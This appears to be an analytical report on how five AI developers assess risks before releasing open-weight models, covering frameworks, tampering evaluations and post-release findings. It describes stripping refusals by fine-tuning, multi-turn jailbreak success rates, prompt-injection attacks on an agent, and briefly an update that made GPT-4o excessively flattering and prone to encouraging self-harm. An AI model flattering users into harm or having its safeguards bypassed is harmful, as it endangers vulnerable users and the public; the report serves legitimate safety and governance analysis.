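Simkin and colleagues name WMDP, a public benchmark, as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Because the test and Ultra's weights are both public, outsiders can run it themselves, including on a version that doesn't refuse requests, which they can't do with a closed model. The document is less developed on other dangers. Simkin and colleagues write that a standard programming benchmark would need adapting to test for malicious code, and that a chemistry benchmark "could be repurposed" to test for toxic compounds.

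Nvidia's top-priority check before a release is Garak, an open-source scanner that tries many known attacks on a model. Nvidia's approach goes back to at least June 2024, when *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) described a Garak scan, human red teaming and a test that used a classifier to rate the safety of the model's answers. (Despite its name, Nemotron-4 is older than the Nemotron 3 family.) On the classifier test, the model was about as safe as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Like Microsoft's tests of Phi, these checks mostly measure how readily a model misbehaves.

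For the Nemotron 3 family, Nvidia has published more about safety training than about dangerous abilities. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a policy that sorts sensitive requests into types and assigns each a suitable response. The model first reasons about why a request may be unsafe, then answers according to the policy. For Ultra, Nvidia added a teacher model for safety in agent tasks, along with training data on malicious code and on hidden instructions planted in documents. Three of the four people who wrote the risk assessment also work on the models, and *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) credits them under safety in its list of contributors.

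Nvidia has also released safety tools for companies that build on open models. It released Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a small open model that detects harmful content in 12 languages, alongside Ultra, according to Positive Technologies' *NVIDIA releases Nemotron‑3 Ultra*. It released Model Risk Bench on 1 December. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) reports that Model Risk Bench combines shared risk definitions, evaluation methods and further training aimed at particular weaknesses, and draws on Nvidia's earlier work with Microsoft. A company can use it to test a model, train the model to behave more safely and test it again. Nvidia could also use Model Risk Bench to publish results for Nemotron 4.

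### What the data and recipes add

With Ultra, Nvidia released the base model, the finished model, major portions of the training data, the training recipe and the environments it used for reinforcement learning.

Open data lets outsiders check how well a developer filtered out harmful material, which they couldn't do for gpt-oss. They can search the published documents for dangerous biology, or train a small model with and without a particular dataset and compare the results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training data curation among the safeguards that matter especially for open weights. Outsiders can only partly check Nemotron's data, though, because Nvidia bought some datasets from vendors and didn't publish everything. The unpublished data could still contain dangerous documents.

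The technical report contains several experiments of this type. In one, Nvidia took a partly trained model with 3 billion active parameters, trained it on another 100 billion tokens that included new legal datasets, and raised its average score on legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. By the usual formula, this training took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. It would cost about $5,000 on a processor that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Law is harmless, but the experiment is also a worked example of how to improve a small model in one subject for little money.

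The release adds little for an attacker who only wants to remove refusals, because Nvidia's base model hasn't been through safety training. The recipes matter more to someone who wants to add skills. Unlike OpenAI, which kept its reinforcement learning system in-house, Nvidia gives away its training software, many of the practice environments and instructions for using them. A worst-case test of Nemotron should therefore assume the attacker has all of these.

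Legitimate users already achieve a lot this way. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the biotech company Lila Sciences, which builds on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, further trained a model that designs recipes for quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, with 61% accuracy. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and cost far less to run. Evidently, a model that is well behind the closed flagships overall can overtake them in a narrow area of chemistry once a skilled team trains it further, which general benchmark scores at release wouldn't have predicted.

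Published data can also strengthen other developers' models. Nvidia has itself benefited from other companies' releases, and Ultra's card lists training data generated by gpt-oss-120b, Phi-4, a small Gemma 3 model and several Chinese open models. Nvidia's scoring formula has no input for what a dataset or recipe makes possible in other developers' models.

### Nvidia's case for openness

Nvidia argues that openness makes AI safer because more defenders can test and strengthen the systems they rely on. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* says that defenders need both closed and open frontier models. It adds that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including permissions, filters and logs, and "not just on whether model weights are open or closed". Computer Weekly also reports the argument that open models let organisations defend themselves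 without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

These views have wide support in the industry. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter backing open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

An outside experiment with Ultra supports the point about the surrounding system. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) found that 70.5% of direct attacks on an undefended Ultra agent succeeded. After researchers added defenses built for each type of task, the rate fell to 2.9%, and the agent remained just as useful. A business that runs Nemotron can install such defenses, but someone who downloads the model to do harm won't.

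## How the companies' grounds for release compare

Of the main open releases by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, only gpt-oss-120b came with published tests of how dangerous an attacker could make the model by modifying it. Google published dangerous-capability scores for Gemma 2 and a one-word CBRN result for Gemma 3. The main reports on Gemma 4, Phi-4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra contain no dangerous-capability results, though the companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

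| | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | Phi-4 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published dangerous-capability test | Biology, cybersecurity, self-improvement | CBRN knowledge | None | None | None in the main model card |
| State of the model | As released, refusals removed, trained for harm | Apparently as released | Content-safety tests only | Harmful-answer tests only, as released | No risk test to judge |
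| Compared with | o3, rival open models, human experts | No comparison published | Earlier Gemma models, on content safety | Phi-3 and rival open models, on harmful answers | No risk comparison published |
| Published threshold | Definition of High, without the deciding scores | Definitions of the CCLs, without scores | Definitions of the CCLs, without scores | None, as the framework came later | Five risk levels, but no rating for Ultra |
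| Named outside reviewer | METR, SecureBio, Daniel Kang | None | None | None | None in the main model card |
| When results appeared | At release | At release, as the word "low" | Content safety only | At release, harmful answers only | No risk results in the main model card |

The state in which a model is tested can matter more than anything else in the table. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on OpenAI's long-form biology test only because it refused to answer. A company that had tested only that version could have truthfully reported a score of zero.

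### Four grounds for release

The companies' reasons for treating a model as safe to release fall into four groups. In the last two, the model counts as below the threshold by default, because nobody has published dangerous-capability tests of that particular model.

| Ground | Releases that rest on it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | gpt-oss-120b, for biology and cybersecurity | Attackers do better than the testers, or the company misjudges where the threshold lies |
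| Testing as released | Gemma 2; Gemma 3 for CBRN only | Refusals hide knowledge, or later training adds skills |
| Inference from size or from another model | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-safeguard, Gemma 3 outside CBRN, probably Gemma 4 | The other model is itself close to the threshold, or the open model is unusually good at one dangerous subject |
| Exclusion from the framework's scope | Phi models since 2025, Aion Instruct, OpenAI's small text tools | The company never looks for the danger |

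Some releases are hard to classify. Gemma 1 and Phi-4 came out before their developers had frameworks. Nemotron 3 Ultra is harder to classify because Nvidia's method covers every model it makes, including Ultra, but Nvidia has published neither a risk level for Ultra nor a reason for thinking it safe to release. Exclusion is the nearest fit, since Nvidia's narrow definition of "frontier" would keep Ultra out of the strictest category. On the published evidence, Ultra is also below the threshold by default.

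Inference from a thoroughly tested flagship can be better evidence than a quick test of the open model itself, so the four grounds don't form a strict ranking. For example, Google learns more about a weaker Gemma from its laboratory trial of Gemini with novices than it would from giving Gemma a multiple-choice quiz, provided it knows how much weaker Gemma is in biology.

Microsoft's rule excludes models by size. It treats Phi-4-reasoning the same as a 1.5-billion-parameter tool that finds addresses in text, because both fall far below the computing threshold. Size is a good ground for excluding the tool, but it is the weakest ground for excluding a model like Phi-4-reasoning, which approached DeepSeek-R1 in reasoning.

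*Beyond the Binary* (2026), an outside assessment of open-weight governance in several jurisdictions, also found wide differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. That grade covers the whole company, but the same two strengths distinguish gpt-oss from the other open releases.

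### xAI and its retired flagships

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, publishes something the other four companies keep closed: its own former flagships. Elon Musk founded the company, which is now SpaceX's AI unit and goes by the name SpaceXAI, according to Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. As TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes the pattern, xAI opens a previous generation after the newer one has stabilised.

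xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024, almost a year before it had a draft safety framework. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quotes xAI's description of Grok-1 as a 314-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned for any particular task. Such a model has no built-in safeguards, such as refusal training, for an attacker to remove, so a risk assessment would have had to examine the knowledge contained in the model.

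The first draft framework from xAI (2025) appeared in February 2025 and applied only to "future models not currently in development". That left out Grok 2 and also Grok 3, which had been in training since about September 2024. In August, xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a *Risk Management Framework* that covers the "development, deployment, and release" of models such as Grok, with no exception for older ones. The new document carries the date 20 August. A few days later, xAI put the weights of Grok 2 online. (Musk called the model Grok 2.5, but the files are labelled Grok 2.)

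As worded, the framework covered the release. But xAI doesn't mention open weights anywhere in it, and its main test for deployment doesn't suit them. A system passes if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To meet that threshold, xAI uses refusal training, standing instructions added to each conversation, and filters for dangerous topics. Downloaded weights don't include the instructions or filters, so Grok could pass as a service even if a downloaded copy answered most of the same questions.

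xAI's other numerical limit is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. It has even less to do with what a stranger could do with the weights.

The framework names four tests that would have been relevant, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Cybench, but xAI published no scores on them with Grok 2. xAI's *Grok 2* page on Hugging Face explains how to download about 500 gigabytes of files and start a server. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry, the model card contains only usage information, and no paper accompanies the model.

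Grok 2 probably still added little risk. Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reports that Musk presented it as the company's best model of the previous year. By August 2025, attackers could already download DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss. xAI could have pointed to the model's age and these rivals in a single paragraph. The files are also roughly eight times as large as those of gpt-oss-120b, so most home computers cannot run the model. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* says the licence restricts commercial use and forbids using Grok 2 to train other large models, though these terms mainly restrain people who intend to comply.

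Grok 3 would be a better test of xAI's policy. Musk promised to release its weights around February 2026 and repeated the promise that month. The weights were still not public in late July, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion.

In the meantime, xAI has revised its framework twice. In December, xAI (2025) kept both numerical limits. In June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced them with "risk tiers" and safety margins, without giving figures. It also made evaluation a precondition for releasing models for public use and said that its safeguards would take the "release and distribution strategy" into account. Since a public download is a distribution strategy, xAI would now have to assess Grok 3 before releasing it openly. It promises to document the results, but not to publish them. The Future of Life Institute's summer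 index gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh.

### Five practices for open weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., Transactions on Machine Learning Research, March 2026) describes five kinds of safeguard that matter particularly for open models. Casper and colleagues looked for each one in the documents of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including one from each of the four companies.

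| Practice | What a developer does | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Keeps dangerous material out of training | OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in a paragraph; Google in one to three sentences |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that dangerous abilities are hard to restore | None |
| Tampering evaluation | Modifies the model as an attacker would, then tests it | OpenAI only |
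| Staged deployment | Widens access gradually before publishing the weights | None |
| Provenance | Makes copies and descendants of the model traceable | None |

The models in question were gpt-oss, Gemma 3, Nemotron Nano and Phi-4. The comparison records what the companies wrote down, and Casper and colleagues caution that a company may have taken steps it didn't report. The comparison also doesn't measure how good the reported work was. It credits OpenAI with curating data, although the company's filter had no visible effect on biology scores, and some of the other paragraphs describe safety training after the main training run rather than filtering before it.

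Companies don't deserve equal blame for every gap. Tamper-resistant training doesn't work well yet. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods fail after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after ordinary changes to the model, such as compressing it or merging it with another. A company that skipped these two practices in 2025 may have judged them useless.

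The case for data curation is stronger. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The resulting model had little knowledge of biological threats, even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The filter also removed many harmless documents. The model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, so an attacker with a search engine can get around part of the protection. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science, which might explain why OpenAI's narrower attempt achieved so little.

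Skipping tampering evaluation is the hardest omission to excuse. Fine-tuning a model to undo its safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI spent far more than that, but most of the gains in its biology tests came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Google, Microsoft or Nvidia could therefore learn most of what they would from a test like OpenAI's by removing refusals, adding a browser and running existing question sets. This cheaper test would probably miss more with Phi-4, because the model had not yet had the reasoning training that later improved it so much.

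None of the four companies reported staged deployment, but xAI arguably practised it unintentionally, because Grok 2 was a closed product for about a year before xAI released its weights. Staged release is meant to let a company see how people misuse a model and adjust its plans. xAI was well placed to do that because it monitors conversations with Grok, but it hasn't published any findings from that year that are relevant to releasing the weights.

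A later review of more models, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), examined 37 open-weight families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices designed for open models. One family met all four, and most met none. Both works found little evidence of evaluations designed for open weights, though they are not fully independent because Casper co-authored both.

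### What outsiders have found since release

Supporters of open weights say outsiders can make up for gaps in a developer's testing. In a letter defending open models, Microsoft (2026) argues that a broad community can examine the models' behavior, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also lists widespread red teaming as a benefit of open weights. Outsiders have tested gpt-oss for general ability and resistance to jailbreaks.

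*Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) placed both gpt-oss models in the middle of the open models, with relative strength in writing code and clear weaknesses in multilingual tasks. This fits OpenAI's claim that the release did little to advance what open models could do. The study also found evidence that models of this type don't improve in proportion to their size. This matters because OpenAI cleared gpt-oss-20b based on tests of the larger model. That reasoning still holds if the smaller model is nearly as good, but it would fail if the smaller model were better at something dangerous.

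Cisco, which sells security software for AI systems, tested how often attackers could get the models to produce prohibited content. Its researchers used the models without outside filters, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could refine the request.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
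| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

All four conversation rates are multiples of 1/98, so Cisco probably ran about 98 conversations per model. That would make the figures uncertain by up to about ten percentage points. Even so, attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded far more often when the attacker could keep trying. The safeguard models did worse than the ordinary ones, but OpenAI built them to classify text and advises against using them for chat.

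None of this contradicts OpenAI, which had already assumed that determined attackers would get past the model's refusals and had judged the model without them. Cisco's result would be a much bigger problem for a company whose case for release rested on the model's good behavior. Microsoft's safety results for Phi and Google's content-safety results for Gemma 4 are evidence of that kind, so similar tests of those models would be more useful than another test of gpt-oss.

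The EvoSafeHarness experiment also measured how Nemotron 3 Ultra behaves under attack. Neither that experiment nor a general ranking such as Arena's can confirm or refute a conclusion about severe risk.

Open weights alone don't give outsiders what they need to test for severe risk. They can modify gpt-oss and run a public test such as WMDP on it, but OpenAI hasn't published the scores that would have counted as High, and its tacit knowledge test is private. People would therefore dispute what a worrying score meant. Government testers could get further because they can work with classified information, but MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open models.

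People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Removing refusals is therefore routine, but the number is not much evidence either way about severe harm, because most of those models may be no better at biology or hacking than the originals.

### How a release-time conclusion expires

After a model's release, better software around it can raise its performance without any change to its weights. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss often failed because of general weaknesses such as misjudging time limits. A program that kept track of the time and of untried ideas might prevent some of those failures. The simple aids that OpenAI tried hardly helped, but that result covers only what was available in August 2025.

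Training methods also improve over time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on solutions to hacking problems written by a predecessor of o3, which helped little, but an attacker today could look for solutions from much stronger models. Nvidia's published recipes and practice environments also make it cheaper to teach an old model new skills. Casper and colleagues describe a related problem, "capability overhangs", in which modest fine-tuning or longer reasoning raises a model's performance well above its advertised scores. They consider these overhangs poorly understood for open models.

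A conclusion about a model's safety can become outdated even if the model's abilities stay the same, because companies revise what counts as dangerous. OpenAI gave weak performance at debugging protocols less weight for GPT-6 Astra than it had for gpt-oss, and Google changed its CBRN standard before it judged Gemini 3 Pro.

The marginal-risk claim, that gpt-oss adds little to what is already available, has become easier to defend with time, even as the claim that nobody can bring the model up to High has become less certain. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. In cybersecurity the gap is four to seven months, according to a UK AI Security Institute analysis described in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Most attackers today would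 therefore start from a newer model than gpt-oss.

The same short gap weakens any argument that an open model is safe because it is behind the flagship. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5 as High in biology. Trailing the flagships probably no longer makes the best open models much safer. Gemma and Phi trail by more than 8 points, so the argument holds for longer in their case.

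All five companies leave some room for reassessment, but their commitments fit open models badly:

- OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to reassess models as techniques for drawing out ability improve. This is the closest match to the problem, but it comes without a schedule, and in the newer governance framework OpenAI says only that assessment "may" take place after deployment.
- Google mainly ties its follow-up checks to new versions of its own models, and outsiders can improve a downloaded Gemma without Google releasing anything.
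- Microsoft repeats its deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk changes materially, but the Phi models apparently never had a first one.
- Nvidia asks for periodic review of models from its middle risk level, and it hasn't said which level Ultra is on.
- xAI fully assesses its frontier models at least once a year, and says it may run smaller evaluations if the basis for accepting a risk has materially changed. A retired Grok probably doesn't count as a frontier model.

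A bad result would also leave these companies with few options. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's closed GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues checked. A new assessment of gpt-oss would matter mostly for later decisions. OpenAI's rules allow it to clear a model derived from gpt-oss based on the August 2025 verdict, however old that verdict is.
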